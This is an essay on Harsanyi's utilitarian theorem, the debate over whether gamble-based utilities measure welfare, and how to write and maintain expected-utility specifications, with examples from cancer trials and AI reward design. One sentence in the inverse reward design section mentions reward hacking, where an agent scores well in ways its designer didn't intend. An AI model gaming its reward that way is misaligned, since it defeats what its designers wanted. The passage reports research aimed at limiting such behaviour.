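The best-known dispute about using numbers from one rule in another is over whether they can be added across people. Utilitarians hold that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, where a person's welfare is how good the outcome is for that person. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), John Stuart Mill and other leading utilitarians argued for their doctrine but took the adding for granted. In 1955, Harsanyi published a theorem that seemed to justify it. But the utilities in the theorem are based on gambles, and economists and philosophers still disagree about whether adding them amounts to adding welfare.

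### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
- The overall ranking of lotteries, which takes everyone into account, satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the *Pareto principle*.

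Harsanyi stated the assumptions in terms of what people prefer. Broome (1987), in *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, restates them in terms of what is good for people, which fits utilitarianism better. Either way, the conclusion is that the overall ranking follows the expectation of a weighted sum,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ to uₙ are the individuals' gamble-based utilities and every weight a is positive.

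Suppose there are only two people, Ann and Bob, and each has a utility from 0 to 100. Let W(40, 70) be the overall utility when Ann's utility is 40 and Bob's is 70, and set W(0, 0) = 0.

1. Compare two lotteries on a fair coin. In the first, heads puts Ann at 40 and Bob at 70, and tails puts both at 0. In the second, heads puts Ann at 40 and Bob at 0, and tails puts Ann at 0 and Bob at 70.
2. Both lotteries give Ann an even chance of 40 or 0, and Bob an even chance of 70 or 0. They are equally good for each person, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.
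3. The overall ranking follows the expectation rule, so ½W(40, 70) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(40, 0) + ½W(0, 70). Since W(0, 0) is 0, W(40, 70) = W(40, 0) + W(0, 70).
4. Now keep Bob at 0. For Ann, being at 40 is as good as a 40 per cent chance of being at 100, and Bob is unaffected. So W(40, 0) = 0.4 × W(100, 0). In the same way, W(0, 70) = 0.7 × W(0, 100).

The overall utility is therefore 0.4 × W(100, 0) + 0.7 × W(0, 100), a weighted sum of Ann's 40 and Bob's 70. The sketch assumes that any result for Ann can occur alongside any result for Bob. Harsanyi relied on this assumption without stating it, and later proofs do not need it.

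The plus sign in the third step comes from averaging over heads and tails, so the theorem's sum comes from the expectation rule. People who value equality may object to the second step, because Ann and Bob fare equally on tails in the first lottery, while in the second one of them is always left with nothing when the other gains. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that anyone who thinks equality is good in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries.

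The second assumption is also open to doubt, even for those who think individuals should satisfy independence. In 1967, Peter Diamond argued that fairness can give society a reason to violate it. If two patients have an equal claim to a single dose of medicine, tossing a coin seems better than just handing it to one of them. But independence implies that the toss is only as good as either result. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes a similar later theorem that assumes none of the expected-utility axioms.

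### When utility is the square root of welfare

Suppose we can measure welfare without gambles and everyone's gamble-based utility is the square root of their welfare. With equal weights, the theorem ranks distributions by the last column of this table.

| Welfare of Ann and Bob | Total welfare | Utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |
| 0 and 100 | 100 | 0 and 10 | 10 |
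| 25 and 25 | 50 | 5 and 5 | 10 |

The sum of utilities is higher when each person has 36 (12 versus 10), but a utilitarian prefers 0 and 100, because they total 100 rather than 72. All three of Harsanyi's assumptions can hold here, so his theorem does not establish utilitarianism by itself.

The last two rows tie because, under the theorem, the ranking of distributions reflects Ann and Bob's caution about gambles. Each regards 25 units of welfare for certain as being as good as an even chance of 0 or 100, since both options have an expected utility of 5. So 25 units each is as good overall as 0 for one person and 100 for the other. The result is a form of *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. If utility were the square of welfare, people would like risk, and the sum would favor 0 and 100 over 50 each by 10,000 to 5,000. Gustafsson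 and Kowalczyk think this link between the right attitude to risk in welfare and the right attitude to inequality is enough to make the theorem important.

In the 1970s, Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. John Weymark later made the objection formal and added that social welfare is a plain sum only under a particular choice of labels. We could label Ann's and Bob's outcomes by the squares of their utilities and rank distributions by the sum of the square roots of the labels. As with equivalent pairs for one person, the ranking would be the same, but the formula would no longer be a plain sum of the labels.

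The word "utility" still causes the kind of confusion that economists warned about in the 1950s. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome urges philosophers not to use it to mean a person's good.

### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi thought Sen was proposing a change of vocabulary, in which Sen would rank policies by a weighted sum of people's gamble-based utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare. He described this as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The complaint would be fair if nothing else had a claim to be called welfare, but Greaves observes that it does not address Sen's worry that something else does.

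Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that comparisons of utility differences have "a direct behavioural meaning", because they correspond to preferences between even gambles. He adds that once economists use such utilities to study risk, they can also be used in ethics. Kenneth Arrow and John Rawls had objected that these utilities reflect only attitudes to gambling, and that such attitudes have no moral significance.

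Gambles do give Ann's utility a behavioural meaning, but two equal steps in her utility need not improve her life equally. Harsanyi must also assume that gambles are the only way, or at least the best way, to compare how much each step improves her life. Sen rejected this assumption. In a dialogue he wrote, one character asks what welfare numbers could stand for if they don't come from gambles, and the other answers that they come from introspection.

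### Defining amounts of good

Another way to complete Harsanyi's argument is to assume that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Broome calls this *Bernoulli's hypothesis*. If it is true, welfare and gamble-based utility can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the square-root case cannot arise.

The hypothesis is hard to believe for someone who already has a scale of welfare. It implies that a person with 50 units should stake them all on an even chance of 101 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, Harsanyi's assumptions imply that utility depends on welfare in the same way for everyone, so there is one correct attitude to risk. Neutrality then stands out because it favours neither caution nor boldness. This might sway someone who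 is otherwise undecided, but it will not persuade anyone who finds caution about welfare plainly reasonable.

Broome's own defence is that we do not start with such a scale. He doubts that we have a clear idea of *how much* better one thing is than another, even when we know which is better. If he is right, we are free to define amounts of good as whatever the expectation rule averages. We can then measure them by comparing gambles. If an even chance of two outcomes is exactly as good as a third, the third lies halfway between the other two.

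On this definition, the amounts of good are 6 and 6 in the first row of the table and 0 and 10 in the second, not the welfare figures listed there, so 36 each contains more good. The definition protects utilitarianism from the square-root case, but it also makes Bernoulli's hypothesis true by stipulation. A prioritarian can no longer use gambles to show that Ann's gain is small but morally weighty, because Ann's gambles now determine the size of the gain.

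Broome and Mathias Risse also argue that cardinal meaning is already part of the theory. Besides ranking lotteries, von Neumann and Morgenstern described an operation that mixes two lotteries in given proportions, and averaging utilities represents that operation. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had overlooked this but still finds the proposal inadequate. According to its abstract, the original criticism can be extended to cover the mixing operation. As with equivalent pairs, relabelled utilities can also represent mixing if the averaging rule changes to match, so the operation alone does not determine which labels measure good.

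### Whether there is anything to disagree with

Greaves agrees with Harsanyi's conclusion but explains the dispute differently. Suppose someone moving cubic boxes asks whether a box "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length. If it means twice the volume, the doorway needs to be only about 26 per cent wider. Everyone agrees which boxes are bigger, but ordinary usage does not settle which of these "twice as big" means. Greaves thinks talk of welfare before the 1940s was probably like this. People more or less agreed about which lives were better, but their words did not pick out a single scale for how much better.

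If that is right, Harsanyi chose one of several permissible meanings and showed that, under that meaning, a weighted form of utilitarianism follows from his assumptions. He neither changed the subject nor made an unsupported claim about welfare, so Greaves calls the Sen–Weymark critique "a semantic storm in a teacup".

Greaves's case depends on rejecting two standards for when a word has a definite meaning. Harsanyi seems to require that each quantity be measurable by observation, but physicists cannot define mass that way without also using force. Sen seems to think introspection is enough, but a person could claim to know by introspection whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word Greaves made up. Greaves instead looks for the meaning that fits how people use a word and picks out a reasonably natural quantity. Gamble-based utility fits usage well, because it comes from judgements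 about how much is worth risking for a given gain. Greaves calls this part of the argument preliminary.

In their replies, Broome suspects that before the theorem there was only an order of better and worse, while Greaves thinks there were several scales and no fact about which one people meant. Sen's objection requires one definite scale, which might turn out to be curved relative to the utilities fixed by gambles.

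### A conflict for believers in total welfare

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen while accepting that welfare has a scale independent of gambles. They imagine an observer who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, and ask whether this observer could also rank lotteries and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. The square-root case shows what goes wrong if the welfare and utility scales differ in more than their zero point and unit.

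1. Toss a coin to decide whether Ann gets 100 units of welfare and Bob gets 0, or the reverse. Each has an expected utility of 5.
2. Giving both of them 36 units for certain has a utility of 6 for each. By the Pareto principle, this is better overall than the toss.
3. The observer ranks both possible results of the toss above 36 each, by 100 to 72. By the independence axiom, the toss is better overall.

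The observer must give something up. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, under some technical conditions, the conflict disappears only if each person's welfare is a positive affine transformation of their gamble-based utility. A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's assumptions must therefore accept that welfare and gamble-based utility are related in this way.

The proof is a problem for utilitarians but not for prioritarians, who rank 36 each above 0 and 100 from the start and so avoid the contradiction. Sen could also reply that asking whether a total-welfare ranking can meet Harsanyi's conditions restates the original question. Greaves objects from the other side that adding a symbol for independent welfare to a proof does not give it a meaning, so if no definite scale exists, the theorem has nothing to match with utility.

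Utilitarians could instead give up the Pareto principle for lotteries, and they have another reason to do so when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90 per cent sure that a coin favors heads, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it favors tails. Both would rather bet on it, with 100 for the winner and 0 for the loser, than have 60 each for certain. But the bet gives a total of 100 however the coin lands, while the certain option gives 120. Ann and Bob agree on the bet because of beliefs that cannot both be right. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, discuss how badly Harsanyi's results carry over from stated probabilities to Savage's framework, where each person supplies their own.

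### One person's scale and another's

The square-root case assumed that a unit of welfare is the same for Ann as for Bob. Even if utility matches welfare perfectly within each life, comparing welfare between lives is a separate problem. Gambles determine a person's utilities only up to an arbitrary choice of zero and unit, so we could double all of Bob's utilities without changing the choices they imply.

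| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Sum | Sum with Bob's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 30 | 110 | 140 |
| Q | 40 | 60 | 100 | 160 |

P wins on the first scale and Q on the second. We can't use Harsanyi's weights to decide which scale is right, because they come from the overall ranking that the theorem assumes. They describe how someone with that ranking trades Ann's utility against Bob's, whether or not the trade reflects how much each of them gains. Harsanyi accepted this, arguing that moral people must act as if they could compare utilities, just as rational people must act as if they assigned probabilities. We could also set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 100, but that treats the difference between them as equally important for someone who would barely notice it and someone whose life depends on it.

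Comparisons of how well off people are would provide a common unit. Suppose Ann at 0 is as well off as Bob at 40, and they are equally well off at 100. Ann's 100 points then cover the same distance as Bob's 60, so each of Bob's points is worth about 1.67 of Ann's. After this conversion, P totals 130 and Q totals 140, so Q is better. Harsanyi used this reasoning to show that anyone who has cardinal utilities and can compare levels between people can also compare differences.

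Harsanyi thought we compare people's utilities all the time, as when someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. To make these comparisons systematic, he imagined a single function that gives anyone's utility from their circumstances and the traits that shape their tastes. We can only estimate this function, and Harsanyi admitted that we may be unable to judge how much others enjoy a kind of art that we don't enjoy ourselves. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that a related attempt to base comparisons on preferences fails. Traits cause people's preferences, but that does not mean everyone would have the same preferences about living with one set of traits rather than another. Broome concludes that the comparisons need some other basis.

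### Measures that could settle it

An independent measure of welfare could show whether gamble-based utilities are curved. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list six candidates, each with its own assumption.

| Measure | Assumption |
|---|---|
| How many people's gains balance one larger gain | Total welfare determines what is best |
| How many years in one state match a year in another | Welfare adds up over time |
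| How much pleasure would make up for a lack of achievement | Different goods contribute separately |
| The number of just-noticeable steps in pleasure | Welfare is pleasure, and every step is equal |
| A hormone level or a rate of nerve firing | Welfare is pleasure, and this quantity tracks it |
| Which changes are bigger improvements | The rankings of changes are orderly |

The first measure cannot test utilitarianism, because it already assumes that utilities should be added. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, favors measuring utility in just-noticeable steps, an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth. These steps would also give different people a common unit. But people who notice finer differences would then count as gaining more from the same improvement, and Greaves sees no particular reason why the number of steps should match how much a change matters.

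The last measure is the most promising, since it doesn't require welfare to be pleasure or to add up over time. Comparing steps gives the value function its scale. The cautious chooser valued Middle at 60 but had a gamble-based utility of 75 for it. If 60 is a fact about how good Middle is for that person, Sen is right that adding the 75 to other people's utilities does not give a sum of welfare.

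Greaves could answer that 60 and 75 are two permissible readings of "how good", like side length and volume. Defending that answer would require showing that careful comparisons of changes are no better a guide to welfare than gambles are, perhaps because people's answers vary with the wording or turn out to be about risk after all. Pointing out that people used the word "welfare" loosely would not be enough. If people's answers stay stable when risk is kept out of the questions, and still differ from the numbers that gambles give, the choice between the two measures is harder to treat as a matter of definition.

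## Reading and maintaining an expected-utility specification

An expected-utility specification is a written statement of goals as utilities, which readers are meant to combine using the expectation rule. The person who applies, checks or revises it is often not the person who wrote it, and that person can't tell from the numbers alone whether they record judgements of value or choices between gambles. For the same person, one can put Middle at 60 and the other at 75.

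### What the numbers need beside them

Someone new to a table of utilities needs further information to use it. The entries below are for the table with Worst at 0, Middle at 40 and Best at 100. As before, S gives Middle for certain, and G gives Best or Worst depending on a coin toss.

| What to record | Entry for this table | A mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Average the utilities, weighted by probability | Squaring the probabilities, which would favor S |
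| Source of the probabilities | Records of past tosses, which suggest that the coin is fair | Relying on a hunch that Best has only a 0.3 chance, which would also favor S |
| Division into worlds | Middle covers two versions, which the author thought equally likely | Keeping 40 after one version becomes more likely |
| Reference outcomes | Worst is 0 and Best is 100 | Comparing this 40 with a 40 from a table with other end points |
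| Method | The author was indifferent between Middle and a 40% chance of Best, otherwise Worst | Reading 40 as a rating of how good Middle is |

Software engineers face a similar problem when they specify what a system should do. The standard statement of their task lists the customer's requirements, the known facts about the system's surroundings, and the design they have to find. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) labels a further part, the decision rule, which determines when a design counts as a solution. The standard rule accepts any design that meets the requirements and fits the surroundings, so it doesn't choose between designs that pass. A customer who wants whichever design also meets the most optional requirements needs a different rule. Utilities are like the requirements and probabilities are like the facts about the surroundings,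 and neither determines the rule.

### When some of the probability is missing

The probabilities may also need a note if they don't add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn to act in many environments. AIXI combines many hypotheses about what will happen, and some of them predict only the beginning of a history, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can total less than 1. We could read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next.

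In one example, an agent chooses action 1 or action 2 in each round and gets a reward equal to the action's number. Half the probability is missing whenever it chooses action 2. The reward in round t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ.

1. If the agent always chooses action 1, nothing is missing, and its total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.
2. If it always chooses action 2 and missing probability means death, its chance of collecting the reward in round t is 1/2ᵗ. The total is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.
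3. If missing probability means ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter's method assumes the worst history that could follow. The lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent gets at least 1 in every round, for a total of 1. It gets an extra 1 in each round that the predictions still cover, which adds ¼ + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The total is 4/3.

So action 1 is better if missing probability means death, and action 2 is better if it means ignorance. The values also depend on the list of possible rewards. If the list included 0, the worst history would have reward 0 from then on, and action 2 would have a value of 2/3 under both readings, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

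Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A specification's author who expects missing probability therefore has to choose an interpretation of it and write that down, along with the utility of a history that breaks off.

Even a specification with no gaps can leave an agent without a best plan. In another example, an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at time t, and rewards are not discounted over time. The agent should press the button eventually, but pressing one step later always earns more, so no plan is best.

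### Reading a number back as a choice

A reader can check a utility without knowing much theory by turning it back into a choice. For any three outcomes in order, the chance of the highest that is just as good as the one in between is

(u(between) − u(lowest)) ÷ (u(highest) − u(lowest)).

For Worst, Middle and Best, the break-even chance is 40 per cent. The author should therefore be willing to give up Middle for a 45 per cent chance of Best and otherwise Worst, but not if the chance of Best is 35 per cent. If the author rejects either choice, the number or the rule is wrong.

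Larger tables allow many more checks. A table with ten outcomes has two reference outcomes and eight numbers from the author's answers, but it contains 120 sets of three outcomes. At least 112 of these sets correspond to questions the author never answered.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes a test like this among eight "sanity checks" for reward functions used to train self-driving cars. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash. To get the highest expected reward, the car should set out whenever its chance of crashing is below 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent, a risk nobody would accept. For the car to stay parked whenever that chance is above one in a million, the reward for a crash would have to be about −10 million.

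Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 papers on autonomous driving. Most, and often all, of the reward functions failed the tests in the first three checks, including the one for risk tolerance. Thirteen of the papers also rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These rewards are hard to interpret as choices between outcomes because they express someone's guess about how to drive well. For example, a penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

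### Utilities in cancer trials

Reading numbers back exposed a problem in planning a real cancer trial. *Defining Utility as a Measure of Preference Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the planned study, which would test four doses of a drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In a dose-finding trial like this one, doctors treat patients in small groups and use the results so far to choose the next group's dose. They want a dose that helps many patients (efficacy) and causes serious side effects in few (toxicity).

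The statisticians first considered a method that asks doctors for three equally good combinations of efficacy and toxicity, draws a curve through them, and adds similar curves for better and worse combinations. They then asked the doctors to compare two points on the same curve, which the method treats as equally good. Within the range of acceptable doses, the doctors strongly preferred one of the points. The curve therefore misrepresented their preferences, although their three original answers may have been accurate.

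An alternative is to give a utility to each of four results for a single patient. In one version, efficacy without toxicity gets 1, both together get 0.25, neither gets 0.15, and toxicity without efficacy gets 0. Hall and colleagues point out a consequence that users may not intend. Whatever four numbers the doctors enter, at any fixed rate of toxicity, the design gives the same expected utility to a drug known to help 75 per cent of patients and a drug equally likely to help all patients or half of them.

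The reason is that the design's outcomes are results for one patient, and one patient has a 75 per cent chance of benefiting either way. But the doctors are choosing a dose for many future patients, and they may want to avoid a drug that helps only half of them. A utility function defined on a single patient's result cannot express that preference.

Hall and colleagues therefore give utilities to the rates themselves. They ask, for example, what guaranteed rate of efficacy would be as good as an even chance of 40 or 60 per cent. A doctor who answers 50 is neutral about risk, and one who answers 47 is cautious. As in prospect theory, losses count for more than gains, and both are measured from a reference point, such as the efficacy of the current treatment. With the settings they used in their simulations, a guaranteed rate of about 69 per cent is as good as the even chance of 100 or 50 per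 cent.

The simulations comprised 2,000 trials in each of ten scenarios, with up to 45 patients per trial. In one scenario, the second-highest dose was best under both sets of utilities. The new design chose it in 54.9 per cent of trials and the older one in 29.2 per cent. The older design did better in a scenario where efficacy hardly varied with dose, by 39.1 to 31 per cent. These results measure how well each design finds the dose that is best under its utilities, so they cannot show whether the utilities match what doctors want.

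The simulations also show why a reader needs the whole decision rule. In one scenario, the four doses had efficacy rates of 55, 75, 85 and 90 per cent and toxicity rates of 35, 42, 47 and 51 per cent. The older design's utilities narrowly favored the highest dose, but a separate rule excluded doses with toxicity above 40 per cent, which left only the lowest. Someone who had the utilities and the expectation rule, but not the threshold, would have expected the design to recommend the highest dose. Hall and colleagues want the utilities to determine more of the recommendation, though their design still has a separate stopping rule.

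The design is easier to maintain because it keeps beliefs separate from goals. If statisticians learn that a drug's efficacy levels off at high doses, they can change the probability model and leave the utilities alone. The main drawback is the extra work at the start. The new design needs at least 11 answers from the doctors, compared with two numbers for the older one, and requires a much better understanding of utility theory. Hall and colleagues say that a preliminary attempt with one clinician took a reasonable time.

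### Adding a world below Worst

Suppose that the author of the original table realises that something worse than Worst could happen. Call it Ruin. The author considers Worst for certain exactly as good as a 90 per cent chance of Middle and a 10 per cent chance of Ruin. Under the expectation rule,

0 = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × u(Ruin),

so Ruin gets −360. The other numbers stay the same, because none of the earlier answers involved Ruin and the reference outcomes are still Worst at 0 and Best at 100.

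The new number implies preferences that the author hasn't considered yet. Worst should be as good as a 78 per cent chance of Best, otherwise Ruin, because 360 ÷ 460 is about 0.78, and Middle should be as good as an 87 per cent chance of Best, otherwise Ruin. If the author would need a 95 per cent chance of Best to risk Ruin rather than accept Worst, Ruin's utility would have to be −1,900 instead of −360, and the author would have to reconsider one of the answers.

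Small errors in the answer to this kind of question can change the resulting utility a lot. If the author had said 89 per cent instead of 90, Ruin would be at −324. At 91 per cent it would be at −404, and at 99 per cent at −3,960. Hall and colleagues advise interviewers to use lotteries between outcomes that are fairly close together and familiar to the person answering. A world like Ruin is unfamiliar and far from the other outcomes, so it makes sense to ask about it in several ways and record the range of answers.

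A maintainer who wants every number between 0 and 100 can rescale the whole table, which puts Ruin at 0, Worst at 78.3 and Middle at 87. This preserves every choice, but other documents that mention "Middle at 40" will be out of date. Changing only Ruin to 0 and Worst to 10 would make Middle as good as a 33 per cent chance of Best, otherwise Worst, instead of a 40 per cent chance.

The addition can also change which option is better if Ruin was already possible. A 2.4 per cent chance of G ending in Ruin is enough to cancel G's advantage over S.

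### Changing the rule

Now suppose that the organisation decides to square probabilities instead of averaging. If the maintainer changes only the rule, S beats G, which reverses the original choice. To keep the author's indifference between Middle and a 40 per cent chance of Best, Middle must fall from 40 to 16, as calculated earlier. The answer about Ruin also needs a new number. Under the squared rule,

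0 = u(Ruin) + 0.9² × (16 − u(Ruin)),

which puts Ruin at about −68 instead of −360.

The new specification matches the old one on both of the author's answers, and it still ranks G above S, by 25 to 16. But it gives different results for other choices.

| Choice | Expectation, with Middle at 40 and Ruin at −360 | Squared rule, with Middle at 16 and Ruin at −68 |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of Middle or Best, against a 65% chance of Best, otherwise Worst | The first, by 70 to 65 | The second, by 42 to 37 |
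| Worst for certain, against a 70% chance of Best, otherwise Ruin | Worst, by 0 to −38 | The gamble, by 14 to 0 |

The last row may surprise an organisation that changed the rule to be more careful, because the new specification allows a gamble on Ruin that the old one ruled out. The author demanded a 90 per cent chance of Middle before risking Ruin. Under the old rule, that demand implied that Ruin is terrible, but under the new rule much of it reflects caution, so it implies that Ruin is less bad.

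Different numbers for Middle and Ruin would not help, because the author's answers determine both. A new rule can reproduce all the old choices with new labels only if it undoes the relabelling, as equivalent pairs do, and then nothing has really changed. Changing the rule therefore requires a new round of questions. It also requires knowing the old rule, because nobody can recover the original 40 and 90 per cent from the table without it.

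### Splitting a world

Middle's 40 covers two versions of Middle. The author would put one at 20 and the other at 60, and thought them equally likely, so the average was 40. Suppose that news arrives which raises the chance of the better version from 50 to 75 per cent. The average becomes

0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 60 = 50,

and S now ties with G. The author's goals haven't changed at all, but anyone who keeps using 40 will wrongly choose G as the better option.

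The old table mixed a belief with a goal. After the split, the maintainer can keep the utilities of 20 and 60 and update only the probabilities. Splitting a world is worthwhile whenever news could change the mix of outcomes inside it, or when different options lead to different mixes. The same problem arises when a table scores a means instead of an end. For example, a utility of 30 for opening a clinic includes a forecast of how many people the clinic will treat.

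The author can't split worlds by every detail, because each yes-or-no detail doubles the number of worlds, and ten details multiply it by 1,024. Instead of listing utilities in a table, the author can write a program that calculates a world's utility from its features as needed. The accuracy of those utilities depends on the program's formula, which may assume, for example, that each feature adds the same amount regardless of the others. But maintainers can store the author's original choices as tests and rerun them after every edit.

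Under the expectation rule, we can safely treat the two versions of Middle as one world as long as their proportions stay fixed. An even chance of Middle or Best is worth 70 whether Middle appears as one world at 40 or as two at 20 and 60. This is not true if we square probabilities. An even chance of the two versions is then worth 20 + ¼ × 40 = 30. If we use that 30 for Middle, an even chance of Middle or Best is worth 47.5, but if we list all three outcomes separately, it is worth 52.5. The independence axiom therefore lets maintainers check one part of a complicated lottery and replace it with a single number.

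### Merging two tables

Two analysts each wrote a table for the same organisation. The second table starts at Middle and includes a world called Ideal, which is better than Best.

| World | First table | Second table | Second table on the first scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | – | – |
| Middle | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Best | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Ideal | – | 100 | 160 |

If we combined the rows without converting them, Ideal would have the same utility as Best, and the second table's Middle would have the same utility as Worst. To convert the second table, we use the two worlds that both analysts included. The step from Middle to Best is 60 points in the first table and 50 in the second, so each point in the second is worth 1.2 in the first. The conversion is 40 + 1.2 × the second number. With only one shared world, we could align the tables at that point but could not find the relative size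 of their units.

The analysts can use a third shared world to check whether their tables agree. Suppose the first analyst puts a world called Good at 70 and the second puts it at 35, which converts to 82 on the first analyst's scale. The first table implies that Good is as good as a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of Best and a 50 per cent chance of Middle. The second implies that the chance of Best would have to be 70 per cent. The analysts have to ask the organisation which is right, because neither of them could defend the average of 70 and 82.

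The conversion also assumes that both analysts used the same decision rule and measurement method. If the second analyst collected ratings instead of choices between gambles, a straight-line conversion may not make the numbers comparable. If the tables describe two different people, we would need a way to compare utilities between people as well as shared worlds.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes another way to combine separate pieces of work. Designers write a reward function for each environment without worrying about whether it suits the others. A program then treats these functions as evidence about a single set of goals. The paper reports that this makes the designers' work easier and leads to better results.

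### Treating the written numbers as evidence

The idea that written numbers are evidence of intent comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. Designers usually have certain situations in mind and choose a reward function that works well in them. *Inverse Reward Design* argues that an agent should interpret the function in that context instead of applying it literally everywhere. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption that a designer is likely to choose a reward function if it leads to behavior in the training environment that is good by the designer's true standards.

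Suppose Ruin could not happen in any situation the author considered, and the table lists it at 0 only because the program needed a number. A table with Ruin at −360 would have led to the same behavior in those situations, so the 0 is no evidence against −360. An agent that reasons this way remains unsure about Ruin's utility.

The agent then needs a rule for choosing when it is uncertain about the table. Suppose it thinks Ruin is equally likely to be worth 0 or −360, and it can choose either Middle for certain or an 80 per cent chance of Best, otherwise Ruin. The gamble is worth 80 if Ruin is worth 0, and 8 if Ruin is worth −360. An agent that averages over the two tables values the gamble at 44 and takes it over Middle, which is worth 40. An agent that requires an option to do well under both tables takes Middle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose cautious planning, and in their experiments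 it helped limit harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent scores well in ways its designer didn't intend.

Later work often has the system ask its user questions. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a system that uses this approach can ask about the situations it is least sure of. In the example, it would ask about Ruin. The method still relies on a correct account of what the designer had in mind, so it faces a version of the ambiguity in inferring rewards from behavior. If the designer did think about Ruin and meant the 0, the agent will be too cautious.

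### Other ways to write down goals

Expected utility has advantages as a format: it has only one rule to learn, it keeps beliefs separate from goals, and a reader can check each number with a question about three outcomes. Its main drawback for readers is that a single number combines how good an outcome is with how the author feels about risk. If the author becomes more or less cautious, maintainers may therefore have to reassess every number.

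A value function with a separate setting for risk deals with both problems. The chooser in the earlier example valued Middle at 60 and wanted a 75 per cent chance of Best in exchange for it. If this person becomes half as averse to risk, a maintainer can halve the setting from 0.0136 to 0.0068 and leave the values alone. The chance of Best the person wants in exchange for Middle then falls to 68 per cent, and for an outcome valued at 34 it falls from 50 to 42 per cent.

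But authors then have to answer two kinds of question, including comparisons of value that some people find hard. Readers also have to trust that one setting works across the whole scale. If Ruin is twice as far below Worst in value as Best is above it, the original setting gives Ruin a utility of about −1,900, although nobody asked the chooser about any gamble involving Ruin. A mistake in the setting affects every choice, whereas a mistake in one row of a utility table affects only the choices that involve that outcome.

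Another option is to give a range instead of an exact number. If an author is sure only that Middle lies between 30 and 60, a 70 per cent chance of Best, otherwise Worst, is better than Middle at every value in that range. But the range doesn't settle the choice between S and G, because G's 50 falls inside it. A table with ranges reflects what the author knows, but it doesn't always determine which option is better.

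*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should leave some comparisons open in this way. It draws on theorems in population ethics, which show that no complete ranking can satisfy several appealing principles about which populations are better. Together, the principles require a circle in which X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and Z is better than X. A partial ranking avoids the contradiction by leaving at least two of these comparisons undecided. It can't accept any two of them, because they would imply the reverse of the third. For example, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

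A system that can't decide which of two options is better still has to do something. Eckersley lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, but concedes that none is ideal. Readers therefore need to know the system's rule for these cases, and maintainers have to keep someone available if that rule is to ask a person.

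Eckersley also considers assigning probabilities to complete rankings, so that a system might be 70 per cent sure that one outcome is better than another. This allows more rules, such as acting on the likelier ranking only when it leads by some margin, but the principles still conflict. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in a circle of n, so the probabilities of violating each one add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. With three comparisons, the best a system can do is give each a one-third chance of being violated.

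Target-based designs do not maximise anything. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), whoever sets the goal states which totals are acceptable for several quantities, without combining them into one score. For example, a shopping robot might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The acceptable set already contains the trade-offs, so nobody has to say how many euros an orange is worth. The paper gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to meet any achievable target if the system has a correct, finite model of its environment in which no situation can occur twice.

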